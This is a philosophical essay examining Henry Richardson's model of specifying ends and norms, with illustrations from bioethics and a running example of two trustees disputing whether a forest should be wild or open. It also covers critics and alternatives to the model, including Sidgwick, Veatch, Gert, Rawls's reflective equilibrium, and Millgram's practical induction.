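Richardson defined specification in a 1990 paper on moral norms, *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*. He returned to it in *Specifying ends* (1994), a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, where he treats it as a relation between two ends as well as between two norms. The definition relies on the idea of an absolute counterpart, which is what a norm becomes when one removes words such as "generally speaking" and applies it to every case. The absolute counterpart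 of "generally speaking, keep your promises" is "always keep your promises". A norm *p* specifies a vaguer norm *q* when four conditions hold:

- *p* and *q* are of the same normative type, so that a requirement specifies a requirement and a permission specifies a permission (same type).
- Everything that satisfies the absolute counterpart of *p* also satisfies the absolute counterpart of *q* (inclusion).
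- *p* adds content about what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom someone is to act, or about how to pursue or conceive an end (added content).
- None of the added content is irrelevant to *q* (relevance).

Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) reproduces the last three conditions, and Nordgren's *Pandemics and the precautionary principle* (2023) lists sameness of type among the model's main features.

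Furlan gives an example from medical ethics. The norm "respect autonomy" is made more specific by telling doctors to follow the advance directives of patients who were once competent and no longer are. (An advance directive is a patient's instruction about future treatment.) Both norms are requirements. Inclusion holds because a doctor who follows such a directive is respecting the patient's autonomy. The specific norm adds whose autonomy is at issue, when, and how to respect it. These details are all relevant to autonomy, whereas a clause about patients who have paid their bills would not be. Inclusion runs in one direction only. Asking a conscious patient before operating also respects autonomy but doesn't involve a directive, so a doctor who adopts the specific norm will still need the general one for other cases.

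The condition about added content excludes changes that only loosen a norm. If Ana went from "keep all of the forest wild" to "keep some of it wild", she would make her end easier to achieve without saying anything more about what wildness is. According to Furlan, Richardson also rules out versions that merely create an exception. An exception can be hard to tell from a specification, as a case in van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues (2018), *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation*, shows. They ask whether trials of new blood-thinning drugs should have included premenopausal women with an irregular heartbeat, who may bleed more on these drugs than other patients. One norm against including them is that the benefits of taking part in a trial should generally outweigh the harms to the participant. They suggest limiting this norm to participants "who are not altruistically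 motivated", so that a woman who wants to help future patients could volunteer.

That clause fits the norm if the norm's purpose is to stop researchers from using people for the benefit of others, because a woman who freely chooses to help is not being used in that way. Otherwise, it may be only an exception made to get the women into the trial. Checking the condition of relevance therefore requires a view about why the original norm matters, and can't be done by comparing the wording of the two versions.

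### Why the first version cannot be absolute

Richardson says that the ends and norms from which people begin need not be "absolute", by which he means strictly universal over all possible acts. His method depends on this. Suppose a doctor must always do what a patient chooses, *q*, and must always give the treatment that benefits the patient most, *r*. If a patient refuses that treatment, no act satisfies both norms. With S(q) for the set of acts that satisfy *q*, and S(r) for those that satisfy *r*, the two sets have no member in common:

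S(q) ∩ S(r) = ∅

Now let *p* be a narrower version of *q*. Every act in S(p) is also in S(q), so S(p) shares no act with S(r) either. Narrowing *r* as well does not help. If two absolute norms truly conflict, the doctor cannot remove the conflict by finding stricter ways to satisfy them.

When the norms hold only generally, the doctor can also limit the cases one of them covers. *Systematic and transparent inclusion of ethical issues and recommendations*, a paper on writing clinical guidelines, gives an example about restraining patients. The original recommendation is that "for most cases" staff should use restraints when a patient can no longer make informed decisions and the care team considers the treatment to be in the patient's interest. The specified version adds the condition that there is no feasible way to get consent from someone such as a relative. If a relative is in the next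 room, the new version no longer recommends restraints, which removes a possible conflict with the norm of respecting the patient's autonomy. The new version would contradict the original if the original covered every case, but it is consistent with a recommendation that covers only most cases.

This example also shows a problem with the condition of inclusion. A nurse who phones the relative and leaves the patient unrestrained has not broken the new recommendation, but has broken the absolute counterpart of the old one. So on a literal reading of the condition, something can satisfy *p* without satisfying *q*. The condition works if one applies it only to the acts that a norm calls for or, if the norm is a prohibition, forbids. The old version called for every use of restraints that the new version calls for. Nordgren's wording, in which the absolute counterpart of the specification is an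 instance of the absolute counterpart of the original, fits this reading better.

Furlan doubts that the idea is coherent. Richardson says both that a specified norm respects the original and that specification modifies the content of a norm, and Furlan cannot see how both could be true. Both can be true in simple cases, as when someone who has promised to visit in the spring settles on the third of April, which keeps the original commitment and adds to it. The objection is more serious when the new clause releases people from something the original seemed to demand. Van der Wilt and colleagues retell an example of Richardson's in which the parents of a severely malformed newborn ask doctors to let the child die by withholding food and water. The deliberators begin with the norm that it is generally wrong to kill innocent persons. They ask why persons deserve respect, answer that it is because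 of their self-consciousness, and limit the norm to those who have self-consciousness or could develop it. If the medical evidence shows that this child almost certainly never will, the norm no longer forbids what the parents ask.

Many people would say that these deliberators have abandoned the norm against killing for a weaker one. Richardson can reply that the norm applied only generally, and so had never settled a case like this. But for someone who understood it as protecting every human infant without exception, the new version is a replacement. Whether a change counts as specification therefore depends partly on what the person was committed to before, which may be unclear even to them.

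### The forest again

Suppose Ana decides that by "wild" she means without lasting human alteration, and Ben decides that by "open" he means that anyone may come to know the forest on foot. Each still has an end. A forest without lasting human alteration is a wild forest, and one that anyone may come to know on foot is an open forest. Ana's version adds what kind of human effect matters and for how long, and Ben's adds who may enter, how and for what purpose. A walking reserve without roads now serves both ends. (Whether the trustees had simply overlooked this option is a separate matter.)

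Ana could make this change because her original end was general, and she had never decided whether an occasional walker would spoil the forest's wildness. If her end had been absolute, she would have wanted the forest to be wild in every sense, including that nobody enters it, and a reserve full of walkers would not have satisfied her.

The new versions also exclude some reserves. If walkers stop coming, brambles will cover a trodden path within a few years, but a gravel path with concrete steps will last for decades, so Ana could accept the trodden path and refuse the gravel one. Nordgren distinguishes removing ambiguity, or settling what type of thing a principle is about, from removing vagueness, or settling how much of it is enough. "Human alteration" removes some of the ambiguity and "lasting" some of the vagueness, though the trustees may still argue about a wooden bridge. Ben may also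 notice that "on foot" leaves out people who use wheelchairs. If "anyone" matters more to him than "on foot", he will have to revise his version, which Richardson's model allows.

The old plan to split the forest is a harder case. "Keep half of it wild" only loosens Ana's end. But "where" is on Richardson's list, so "keep the forest wild north of the stream" might count as a specification, depending on why she chose the stream. It would count if she chose it because the oldest trees and the owls are all on the north side, since the boundary would then be connected to wildness. If she chose it only because it divides the land into equal halves, the boundary would be a concession to reach a deal with Ben.

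The definition also allows some poor specifications. If Ben said that anyone may walk in the forest on the 29th of February, he would have added a "when", and everyone who came that day would find the forest open. Richardson needs further standards to explain why this is a poor specification of "open".

### Deducing, finding means and weighing

Specifying an end differs from deducing a case from a rule. If the trustees ban motor vehicles and a boy arrives on a moped, they can deduce that he must leave it at the gate. But nobody could deduce "without lasting human alteration" from "wild", since "wild" could equally have been specified as "entered by nobody". Nordgren gives the example of the Swedish Corona Commission, which reviewed Sweden's response to COVID-19 and recommended a precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should act against a threat even while information is uncertain.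 The commission thought Sweden should have temporarily closed restaurants and other indoor venues and temporarily banned entry to the country, but it did not favour lockdowns, which other countries imposed for precautionary reasons. The disagreement was partly about facts, such as whether lockdowns work. But the commission also thought that lockdowns restrict people's freedom unjustifiably, and nobody can derive that from a principle that only requires acting in time.

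Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, objects that specification, once fully spelled out, looks astonishingly similar to deduction as legal theorists understand it. The objection is partly right. A judge who applies a ban on vehicles to a moped must first decide that a moped is a vehicle, and the verdict then follows from that premise and the ban. Richardson, as quoted by Nordgren, similarly says that after adequate specification "it will be sufficiently obvious what ought to be done". Both agree that deduction comes at the end. But the judge did not deduce the premise about mopeds from the ban, and "specification" names the work of finding such premises. If legal theorists count that work as part of deduction, the dispute is mostly about terminology.

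Specification is easier to distinguish from the search for causal means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes Candace Vogler's distinction between means and parts. For someone making a persimmon and hazelnut salad, buying the watercress is a means, while chopping the nuts is part of making the salad. A cook who wanted only "a salad" would first have to decide on this one. That decision specifies the end, and is neither a means to making the salad nor a part of making it. Likewise, the gate and the dead trees both serve the forest's wildness, and Ana specifies that end when she decides what the wildness should be.

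When we weigh conflicting ends, we decide which should take priority this time and leave the ends themselves unchanged. *Compassionate Principlism* retells an example from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress about a doctor who must choose between staying late with a patient in need and taking her son to the library as she promised. She considers how urgent each is and whether a colleague could take over. If the patient is likely to die without her, the patient's life weighs more. Furlan quotes Richardson's objection to the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of weighing by intuition. The doctor might instead ask what she owes her son. If she owes him regular time together, which they could have on Saturday, she can stay at the hospital tonight without failing him.

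Sometimes a more careful account of a value makes it unnecessary to weigh that value against others. *On value compatibility* discusses the principle of equal concern in distributing COVID-19 vaccines. That principle could mean equal spending on each person, equal access for people with equal need, or equal health at the end. Only some of these are compatible with the other values at stake, and a planner who chooses one of those has less to weigh.

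Critics suspect that specifying ends still involves weighing them, only less openly. The bioethicist Robert Veatch, whom Furlan quotes, argues that people who specify seem to be ranking principles without admitting it. In the forest example, the trustees added "on foot" to Ben's end but did not add "apart from one road" to Ana's. They may have decided that wildness matters more and then written the clauses to match. To answer this objection, Richardson has to show that the trustees could have a reason for their choice of clauses that is not simply a judgement about which end matters more. Even if he succeeds, the method may have limits. *Brevi riflessioni sullo specificazionismo morale, e i suoi limiti* (2025), an Italian paper on Richardson's model, finds it useful for clearing up apparent conflicts but less effective in hard cases where fundamental principles collide. We should expect this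 if some principles conflict under every reasonable reading.

### The doctor who prefers law

People also change their ends by replacing one with another. In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, Garver describes someone who wants to be a doctor, but the more she learns about becoming and being one, the better law school looks. Garver says that she drops her initial end for one that she now sees as better. Under Richardson's definition, too, she has replaced her end rather than specified it. Inclusion fails because practising law is not a way of practising medicine, and adding a clause about when or how to be a doctor cannot produce the end of being a lawyer.

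However, she may have wanted to be a doctor because she wanted skilled work that helps people in trouble. In that case, "be a doctor" was one specification of this wider end, and "be a lawyer" is another. It can then be true both that she has swapped one career end for another and that she has kept the wider end but changed her mind about what it involves.

But one can always find a wider end. If she became a professional gambler instead, a friend could say that she had always wanted an interesting life. Stigler and Becker's appeal to very abstract tastes carried a similar risk. The wider end should count only if there is evidence that she had it before she changed her plans and that it could have ruled out some choices. If she turned down a well-paid job in cosmetic surgery because nobody there was in trouble, the wish to help people was already guiding her. If nothing she did or thought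 before depended on the wider end, she has probably changed her mind about what she wants.

A change of this kind can be rational. She learned what doctors do all day and therefore judged law to be better, and Garver counts this as deliberation about ends. Specification is thus only one way to reason about ends, though it shows most clearly what stays the same.

### Deliberating from an end and about it

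Richardson discusses several obstacles to the idea that people can reason about final ends. The first, which concerns the scope of deliberation, is that deliberation starts from ends and so cannot be about them. Aristotle's doctor assumes the end of healing and looks for a treatment. If he questioned that end, he would seem to have no basis for judging one treatment better than another.

A person can deliberate both from an end and about it. The objection would succeed if she had to question all her ends at once, but she doesn't. The members of a club, for example, can use the amendment procedure in their constitution to rewrite that constitution. When Ana asks what "wild" should mean, she starts from a rough idea of wildness that already excludes car parks, and she tests each proposal against it. A forest with a discreet car park fails, and a forest without lasting human alteration passes.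 She has deliberated about her end as well as from it, because she finishes with a more definite version of it.

Richardson concedes in *Specifying ends* that an opponent may call this "a purely verbal victory". There may be no contradiction in talking of deliberation about ends, but it doesn't follow that deliberation can change an end rationally. This reply draws on Hume's point that ends are closely connected with motivation in a way that ordinary beliefs are not. Richardson says he cannot dismiss this point because he accepts a form of internalism about reasons, the view that a person's reasons for acting must connect with what can move that person. So if an argument leads Ana to a new end, it must be possible to explain why she would care about that end.

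Specification makes this easier to explain. Ana already wants the forest to be wild. If she comes to see that the wildness worth having is the absence of lasting human alteration, she can want that for the same reasons, and argument alone doesn't have to create a desire in her. If she agrees with every step and still feels nothing for a forest with walkers in it, she should suspect that the new version leaves out what she cared about. More seems to change in Garver's example, where someone begins by wanting national security, a goal apart from his own actions, and through deliberation comes to choose courageous deeds for their own sake. His wish for security explains why he would value courage as a means, but not why he would still value it if the country were safe, so here deliberation must do more than pass on a desire he already had.

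A Humean can still fairly reply that Ana's wish for a wild forest could support "entered by nobody" as easily as "without lasting human alteration", so the wish cannot explain why she chose one over the other. Perhaps she was tired of arguing with Ben, and her desire to stop settled the matter. To answer this, a defender of reasoning about ends has to say what could make one version better than the other, apart from Ana's wanting it more.

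## What makes one way of specifying an end better than another

Ana's wish for a wild forest fits several versions of "wild", so she needs a standard for choosing among them. If "entered by nobody" and "without lasting human alteration" would each give her some amount of a further good, such as pleasure, she could use that good as a common measure and choose the version that gives more. But then she and Ben could also use it to settle their disagreement, and would have little reason to spend time refining their ends.

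Richardson calls this difficulty the system obstacle. He explains in *Value incommensurability* (1994), a chapter of his book, that it threatens reasoning about ends whether or not all values have a common measure. If they do, deliberating means maximising whatever it measures, which people take for granted. If they don't, it is hard to see how anyone could decide rationally when ends conflict.

### Sidgwick's argument for a common measure

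In *Is commensurability a prerequisite of rational choice?* (1994), Richardson adapts an example of Kant's. A man at an enlightening philosophy lecture must choose between staying and going home to dinner with his family. Many people, including philosophers, assume he cannot choose rationally unless he finds a common measure for the two.

Richardson's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines such a measure. Two options are deliberatively commensurable if a person can adequately represent the force of everything that bears on the choice along one dimension of value, before choosing or at least independently of choosing. Without that condition on timing or independence, the definition would be empty, since a man who has already gone home for dinner can always say that dinner had more value.

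This definition concerns deliberation. All values might in fact lie on a single scale that nobody can read, and then the man would gain nothing by trying to consult it. Even a readable scale might not be the best guide. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of Ann, who faces an important investment decision after a long, stressful day. The reasons for and against investing may differ only in strength, but her tiredness is a reason not to act tonight on her own comparison of them.

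John Stuart Mill argued that practical reasoning needs one ultimate "umpire" principle, which for him was the principle of utility. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, made explicit what this argument assumes, and called it the principle of superior validity. It supplies the first two steps below:

1. When two considerations conflict, a person can resolve the conflict rationally only by appealing to a third.
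2. The third must be both more general and more firmly warranted than the other two.
3. If two of these higher principles can conflict, the person needs another above them.
4. The series must stop somewhere, and it can stop only at a principle that has no rival.
5. Therefore, anyone who can resolve every conflict rationally has one supreme principle by which to compare everything else.

Sidgwick's supreme principle was to produce the greatest happiness. A follower of his would tell Ana to choose whichever version of "wild" makes people happiest overall, which would make the forest's wildness a means to happiness.

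The conclusion does not quite amount to a common measure, because a supreme principle could instead be a fixed order of priority. Furlan mentions the bioethicist Tristram Engelhardt, who always puts autonomy before beneficence, and a doctor could follow that order without measuring either. Sidgwick would presumably have asked what justifies the order and looked for a more general principle. But his search failed by his own standard, because he thought it rational to pursue one's own happiness and also rational to pursue everyone's, and he found no higher principle to decide between them when they conflict.

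### Why the general principle need not win

Richardson rejects the second step. Sidgwick assumes that the more authoritative of two claims is also the more general, but a specific claim can have more authority than a general one. Richardson writes, in a passage Garver quotes, that "the most concrete propositions are among the firmest." Ana is surer that felling the oldest oaks for a car park would spoil the forest's wildness than she is of any definition of wildness. She would therefore be right to reject a definition that implied the car park did no harm.

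Sidgwick offers a possible answer in the preface to *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), where he says he thought reflection on ordinary morality keeps revealing an "implicit reference to some further end and standard". Perhaps Ana is sure about the oaks only because she already relies on a general principle she has not put into words. But even if a principle explains why her judgement is true, she can be surer of the judgement than of the explanation. People knew that seven and five make twelve long before anyone wrote down axioms for arithmetic, and they would have rejected any axioms that implied otherwise.

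Scholars disagree about how far Sidgwick relied on axioms. Skelton (2010) reports in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* that Rawls read Sidgwick as defending utilitarianism by its fit with common-sense morality, whereas Peter Singer thinks he rested it on self-evident propositions. If Rawls is right, Sidgwick's practice was closer to Richardson's than the principle of superior validity suggests.

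### Revising from both ends

If people are to resolve a conflict between ends without appealing to a higher principle, they need another method. Richardson takes one from the political philosopher John Rawls, who wrote that when considerations conflict "we work from both ends." A person may revise a particular judgement to fit a principle or revise the principle to fit the judgement. The aim is coherence, which means that ends, norms and judgements support one another and do not contradict each other.

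Suppose Ana has two firm opinions about which parts of the forest are wild. She has never thought of the spruce plantation at the northern edge as wild, though nobody ever goes there. She has always thought of the part by the stream as the wildest, though it has a faint path that she walked as a child. Specifying "wild" as "without lasting human alteration" fits both opinions, since the plantation's straight rows are a lasting alteration and the path would vanish in a few summers, whereas "entered by nobody" gets both places wrong. The specification that fits also explains why she had both opinions, which had seemed unconnected.

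Then she remembers a ruined sheepfold, two centuries old and covered in moss, which she has never thought of as a blemish. Under the new definition it is one, because it is a lasting human alteration. She could decide that she was being sentimental and change her judgement of the sheepfold, or she could revise the definition to exclude only alterations that stop the forest from renewing itself. Revising the definition would allow the sheepfold and still exclude the spruce, but she would have to check what it implies about a disused quarry.

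In *Practical coherence* (1994), Richardson says that if any of our commitments are secure starting points, they are probably specific and scattered among the rest. Connecting them lets them jointly support a more general view. It can also justify steps that are not deductions, such as Ana's step from "wild" to "without lasting human alteration", which the plantation and the path both support.

Ana now has a reason for her choice besides how strongly she wants it. If she had chosen the new version only because she was tired of arguing with Ben, it would be a remarkable coincidence that it fits what she thought about spruce trees and a childhood path long before the argument began. A Humean may say that these opinions express further desires. Even if they do, they bear on which version is better, and she could have made a mistake by overlooking them.

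### The deliberator has the last word

But if Ana simply adopted the most coherent set of commitments, coherence would be the common measure that Richardson says she does not need. In *Reflective sovereignty*, Richardson (1994) asks whether his approach can systematise a person's commitments without covertly constructing such a measure.

Richardson answers that the standard of coherence is itself open to revision. Ana might care most about having one simple idea that covers nearly every case, or about fitting each case exactly, even if the result is untidy. She has to decide what sort of coherence is worth having, and she can do that only in light of her other commitments. Richardson says the deliberator keeps "reflective sovereignty" even when she uses the standard.

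A common measure also has to represent the force of the considerations independently of the choice, but Ana changes the considerations as she chooses. An opponent could reply that she could list every possible set of revised ends in advance and score each for coherence. Nobody could do this in practice, and even if she could, the scores would depend on a standard she is free to revise.

For Sidgwick, justification stops at a principle. On Richardson's model it has no fixed stopping place, and in words that Garver quotes, "it is the sovereign deliberator who declares closure". This answers the worry that reasoning could never end without a supreme principle, but the deliberator can still stop in the wrong place, just as a supreme court can make a wrong decision that nobody can appeal.

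Garver points out that an end supported by reasons today may lose that support tomorrow, so someone who cares deeply about an end may prefer to hold it without reasons. Garver also suggests that Mill and Sidgwick had a practical motive for demanding a common measure. They feared that if people had to defend their ends in public, fewer would dare to live in unusual ways. Their fear resembles Arrow's concern about elites who claim to know what is good for others. But Richardson makes each deliberator sovereign over her own ends, so his account does not by itself entitle anyone else to revise them.

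### Ultimate ends

A doubter could accept all this for most ends and still hold that we cannot reason about the ultimate ones. Hume's man who exercises can give reasons until he gets to pleasure, for which he has none. Richardson calls this the source obstacle. If an ultimate end is the source of justification for everything else a person seeks, nothing seems left to justify it or a change to it.

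Richardson replies that ultimate ends do not play this role. As Garver explains, an ultimate end organises other ends and gives them meaning without justifying them. Garver compares this with the philosopher Charles Taylor's remark that it is truer to say a good life is good partly because it includes contemplation than to say contemplation is good because it figures in a good life.

Suppose Ben's ultimate end is a life in which people are at home in the place where they live. He wants the forest open, helps at the school and knows his neighbours. He would value each of these even without this larger idea, but through it he sees how they belong together. He also values being alone in the forest at dawn, which doesn't fit his idea of neighbourly life. He may conclude that being at home somewhere includes knowing it without company. If so, he has revised his ultimate end by reasoning from something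 less general, as Ana did with the spruce.

This works for Ben because his ultimate end is made up of activities he values anyway. Garver notes that Kant conceived of ultimate ends as persons, Bentham as states of affairs, and Aristotle as activities, and that Richardson's conclusions are close to Aristotle's. A follower of Bentham thinks mornings in the forest are good only for the pleasure they produce, and so cannot use them to correct the end of pleasure. Such a person could still ask what counts as pleasure, but someone whose other ends are all means to a single one would have much less to reason with. Richardson's reply therefore shows only that some ultimate ends are open to this kind of revision.

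### The coherent fanatic

If coherence is the standard, a fanatic may seem to meet it better than most people. A man who wants his nation to be pure might give up the friends who do not fit, stop reading what troubles him and explain away every impulse of pity as weakness. His ends would then support one another perfectly, unlike Ana's.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richardson describes mutual support as a necessary aspect of justification but warns against treating this as a definition, so he does not claim that coherence is all there is to justification. The commitments a person starts from also matter. According to the encyclopedia's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the mainstream view admits only considered judgements, which Rawls described as those in which our moral capacities are most likely to operate without distortion. The fanatic formed many of his judgements in anger and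 discarded others because they were inconvenient, which is a bad reason to discard evidence.

This filter will not exclude every fanatic. Beauchamp's conditions for a considered judgement include that the person be impartial, competent, and willing to apply the judgement to all relevantly similar cases. Furlan finds that utilitarian and Kantian principles meet these conditions as easily as the principles Beauchamp favours. A calm fanatic who would accept his own expulsion if he turned out to have the wrong ancestors might meet them too.

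The objection is right that coherence gives someone who starts far enough from decency no reason to change. But a common measure does no better, since a fanatic can also have a supreme principle, and many do. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, even thought that belief in ultimate ends contributes to fanaticism. A person who has to honor many separate commitments is harder to lead astray than one who has subordinated them all to a single end. Ana starts with ordinary attachments, so she can use coherence to show that one version of her end is better than another, even though she could not use it to show a stranger that her attachments were the right ones to start from.

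### Whether specification hides a weighing of values

Veatch suspected that people who specify their principles are secretly ranking them, and bioethicists have argued about this at length. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook made four general principles standard in medical ethics, adopted specification in later editions but kept balancing for the conflicts that remain. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser defend a system of moral rules about harm. Richardson argued that Gert, Culver and Clouser in effect resolve conflicts by weighing harms that have no common scale because they differ in kind, and that Beauchamp and Childress would do better to keep specifying instead of balancing. He complained that talk of balancing "tends to mask the real reasons at work" and gives people an excuse for laziness.

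Gert and his colleagues replied in *Common morality versus specified principlism* (2000) that the mistake is to start from free-standing principles, whether or not one specifies them. They regard morality as a complete public system, which includes rules, ideals, a list of morally relevant features and a procedure for deciding when breaking a rule is justified. They argue more for drawing the details from the system as a whole than for weighing. Richardson appeals to coherence for a similar purpose, but he does not think the system is already complete.

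*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) argues that Richardson's complaint applies to his own view. In one of its cases, a Jehovah's Witness parent refuses a blood transfusion that their child needs. Beauchamp specifies the norm of respecting parents' refusals by adding "unless the refusal constitutes child abuse, child neglect, or violates a right". Refusing the blood counts as neglect, so the norm no longer protects the refusal and the conflict disappears. But it counts as neglect only because the child would die without the transfusion and the treatment carries little risk or burden. If the treatment were painful and unlikely to work, refusing it might not be neglect, and a doctor who looked up the rule would not see why.

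The paper discusses a harder case from the bioethicist Carson Strong. A baby girl has trisomy 18, a chromosomal disorder, with serious heart defects and an oesophagus that does not reach her stomach. She has a ten per cent chance of surviving her first year, and would be severely mentally impaired if she did. Her parents want neither surgery nor continued feeding. Richardson had proposed, for a similar but simpler case, that doctors respect parents' reasonable choices as long as those choices respect the child's rights. That norm does not settle whether this child has a right to the surgery, and the paper argues that settling it requires weighing her prospects against the burdens of treatment and the parents' authority.

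The paper also finds weighing in Richardson's own work, including a detailed example about whether someone may use disposable nappies despite the harm to the environment. Richardson accepts contextual balancing, his term for weighing that the content of a single principle requires. For example, a surgeon must compare the harms and benefits of an operation to follow "do no harm". He rejects global balancing, which compares the demands of different principles. The paper replies that the surgeon's task is no easier, because death, a changed personality and the loss of a hand can't be measured on one scale either. If the lack of a scale rules out global balancing, it should rule out contextual balancing too.

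That criticism seems right, but it helps Richardson in another way. The paper recommends deliberative balancing, in which people give reasons for treating one value as more important in the case at hand. It accepts that some values are incommensurable and does not propose a common scale. This kind of weighing does not depend on Sidgwick's argument. In W. D. Ross's example, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend to prevent a serious accident. Richardson remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we can call the duty to prevent the accident stronger, but that this adds nothing to the judgement that the person ought to prevent it. If "weighing" means only judging what to do after considering everything at stake, people who specify ends sometimes weigh, but the objection does not show that they need a common measure.

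The remaining dispute is over whether the ends change. People who balance leave their ends as they were and accept a loss. According to the 2006 paper, this is an advantage, because a doctor who overrides the parents will know that something of value has been lost. People who specify come to think that the end, properly understood, never required what they gave up. This suggests a way to tell balancing from specifying. If Ana has really come to understand wildness as the absence of lasting alteration, she should not feel a loss when she sees a walker on the stream path. If she does, she has probably weighed her end against Ben's and written the clause afterwards.

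The plantation and the path also help to answer Veatch. The grounds they gave Ana for her clause concern only wildness, so she could have reached it without considering how much Ben's end matters. The doctors in Strong's case have no such independent grounds, because whether the baby has a right to surgery depends on the same prospects and burdens that made the case hard. Specification can replace weighing when someone has independent grounds for a clause, but otherwise it may only record the result of weighing.

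### Convenient reinterpretations

People can also choose the clause that suits them. When a patient needs the doctor on Tuesday evening, she decides that the regular time she owes her son is on Saturdays. When she is offered a conference on Saturday, she decides that it is in the school holidays. Both versions add a "when" to the original norm and satisfy the formal definition of specification. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* quotes Beauchamp and Childress's own warning that specification "may be arbitrary, lack impartiality, or fail for other reasons." Furlan adds that its supporters have not yet fully worked out a method for comparing rival specifications.

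Checking for coherence is at least part of a method. The doctor can ask why she owes her son regular time. If the reason is that he should be able to count on her, seeing him on Saturdays is enough, but seeing him properly only in August is not. She can ask whether she would accept the August arrangement from his father, a test in the spirit of Kant's demand that people not make exceptions for themselves. She can also notice that her view of what she owes him changes whenever her schedule changes.

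These checks depend on judgements that may themselves be unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that people's moral judgements, even those of professional philosophers, vary with the order in which they consider the cases. Ana might have drawn a different lesson if she had thought of the sheepfold before the spruce. She can reconsider the cases in another order and see whether she reaches the same version. A determined self-deceiver could pass all of these checks by adjusting one judgement after another, but could just as easily give convenient weights to values or convenient numbers to options. Other people's questions may be a better safeguard than private reflection.

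### Which details are relevant

Richardson's definition requires the added content to be relevant to the original norm but includes no test of relevance. Paulo argues that a comparison with legal theory shows some of specification's limits, and the comparison is useful here. A judge deciding whether a ban on vehicles covers a moped can consult the statute's purpose and earlier cases, but Ana has no body of precedent about wildness. Furlan finds the same gap in Beauchamp, who tells people to extend a judgement to relevantly similar cases without explaining which cases those are.

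Philosophers have tried to fill the gap with lists. Medieval casuists, who reasoned about ethics case by case, used a list of questions nearly identical to the one in Richardson's definition. But the answers to those questions cover all the features of an act, and only some of those features matter. Gert lists the features that matter when someone breaks a moral rule. One is whether the person broke it intentionally or only knowingly, and people who reject that distinction will reject that part of his list.

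A complete list of the features that matter may be impossible, because a feature can matter in one case and not in another. James Rachels imagined a greedy cousin who finds a boy unconscious in the bath. In one version the cousin turns on the tap to drown him, and in the other the water is already running and the cousin sits down and waits. The cousin seems equally wicked in both, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter. But it may matter a great deal in a hospital even if it doesn't matter here. Furlan argues that if there is no limit to the features that might matter, anyone who tries to specify a norm completely will end up with something like the American tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages, and will still need judgement to apply it.

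Richardson need not aim at completeness. Ana wants a version of "wild" to guide her in this forest, and she can revise it if something unexpected turns up. She judges what is relevant by asking what she values in wildness and which comparisons help her see it. Richardson admits in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that philosophers can say little of use about choosing between competing comparisons. He asks, for instance, whether paying a surrogate mother is more like paying a babysitter or paying a prostitute. The answer depends on what, if anything, one thinks is wrong with prostitution, and no formal rule could settle that.

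*Principlism's Balancing Act* goes further, arguing that bioethicists who rely on general principles need a theory of the good, because both specifying and balancing involve an appeal to human goods and evils. That appeal is hard to deny, but the need for a theory doesn't follow if Richardson is right about authority. Ana appeals to a good whenever she judges that the plantation isn't wild, and she can be confident in that judgment without a theory of the good. The objection about relevance therefore succeeds against anyone who hoped for a mechanical test. It applies equally to the alternatives, since someone who balances must decide what to weigh, and someone who assigns utilities must decide which differences make two options distinct.

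### Where new ends come from

Ana improved her end by comparing it with commitments she already had. Coherence is less help to someone without enough commitments to guide them, such as a young person with no idea what to live for, or a widower whose ends all involved his wife. Several philosophers have described how such people could acquire new ends for good reasons.

David Schmidtz, in *Rational Choice and Moral Agency* (1995), starts with ends that a person can achieve only by acquiring other ends. He calls them maieutic, from the Greek word for midwifery. For example, a student who wants to settle on a career has to come to want a particular career. If she settles on medicine, she has acquired a new end, and she had a good reason to acquire one.

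Schmidtz's account shows how a person can have a reason to acquire a final end without then pursuing it as a means. Someone might choose medicine because she wants to settle on a career. Medicine may seem a mere means to having a career, but once she has settled on it, that wish is satisfied and can no longer motivate her to work a night shift. If she still wants to be a doctor, she now wants it for some other reason, which may be its own sake. The account is less helpful about which end to acquire, since law would have satisfied her wish to settle on a career equally well.

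Mill thought people should find out through "experiments in living", in which someone takes up a way of life and sees whether it works. If the person already knows what "working" means, the experiment is only a search for means. Richardson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if the person remains open about what happiness consists of, the experiment may also reveal part of it. Ben could spend a year walking to the forest and discover that getting to know a place slowly is part of what he wants from life.

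Dewey went further and treated all of practical life as experimental, holding that a person should be as ready to rethink the aim as the method. Richardson learned from him but thinks he exaggerated. As Richardson reads him, Dewey stressed that any commitment can be revised and so saw little point in building even a provisional theory of one's ends. But without such a theory, it is hard to see how Ben could apply what he learns from one experiment to the next. Richardson also rejects a model of reasoning from cases that makes room for theory by limiting what people may revise. He wants people to be free to revise anything and still connect their commitments into a system.

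Experiments in living can change the person who judges the result. After a year of walking, Ben will have stronger legs and new habits, and he may approve of walking because it has shaped his tastes. A year of driving might have made him equally fond of driving. He can reduce the problem by asking whether walking helps him make sense of things he already cared about before the year began, such as the school and his mornings alone. But he cannot judge both lives from outside, so the experiment is less conclusive than a test of which path is shorter.

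In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argues that people learn from experience what is worth wanting, generalising about what is worth doing much as they generalise about facts. Buckareff, who reviewed the book, gives the example of a drinker who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness. He concludes that Guinness is worth drinking, and this guides what he orders next. Pleasure is central to this account because Millgram treats it as a judgement that something is good. Disappointment likewise counts against an end. If Ben drives to the middle of the forest on three fine days and each time feels that he has missed something, he has evidence that arriving by car is not what he should want.

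Millgram also argues that nobody can do without this kind of inference. People cannot just decide to have a desire, he says, and anyone who uses a desire as a reason is committed to the desire having some support. They also need to reconcile their concerns to act as one person and not as a collection of impulses. The judgements that connect these concerns have to come from experience, because people keep meeting situations that their existing desires do not cover.

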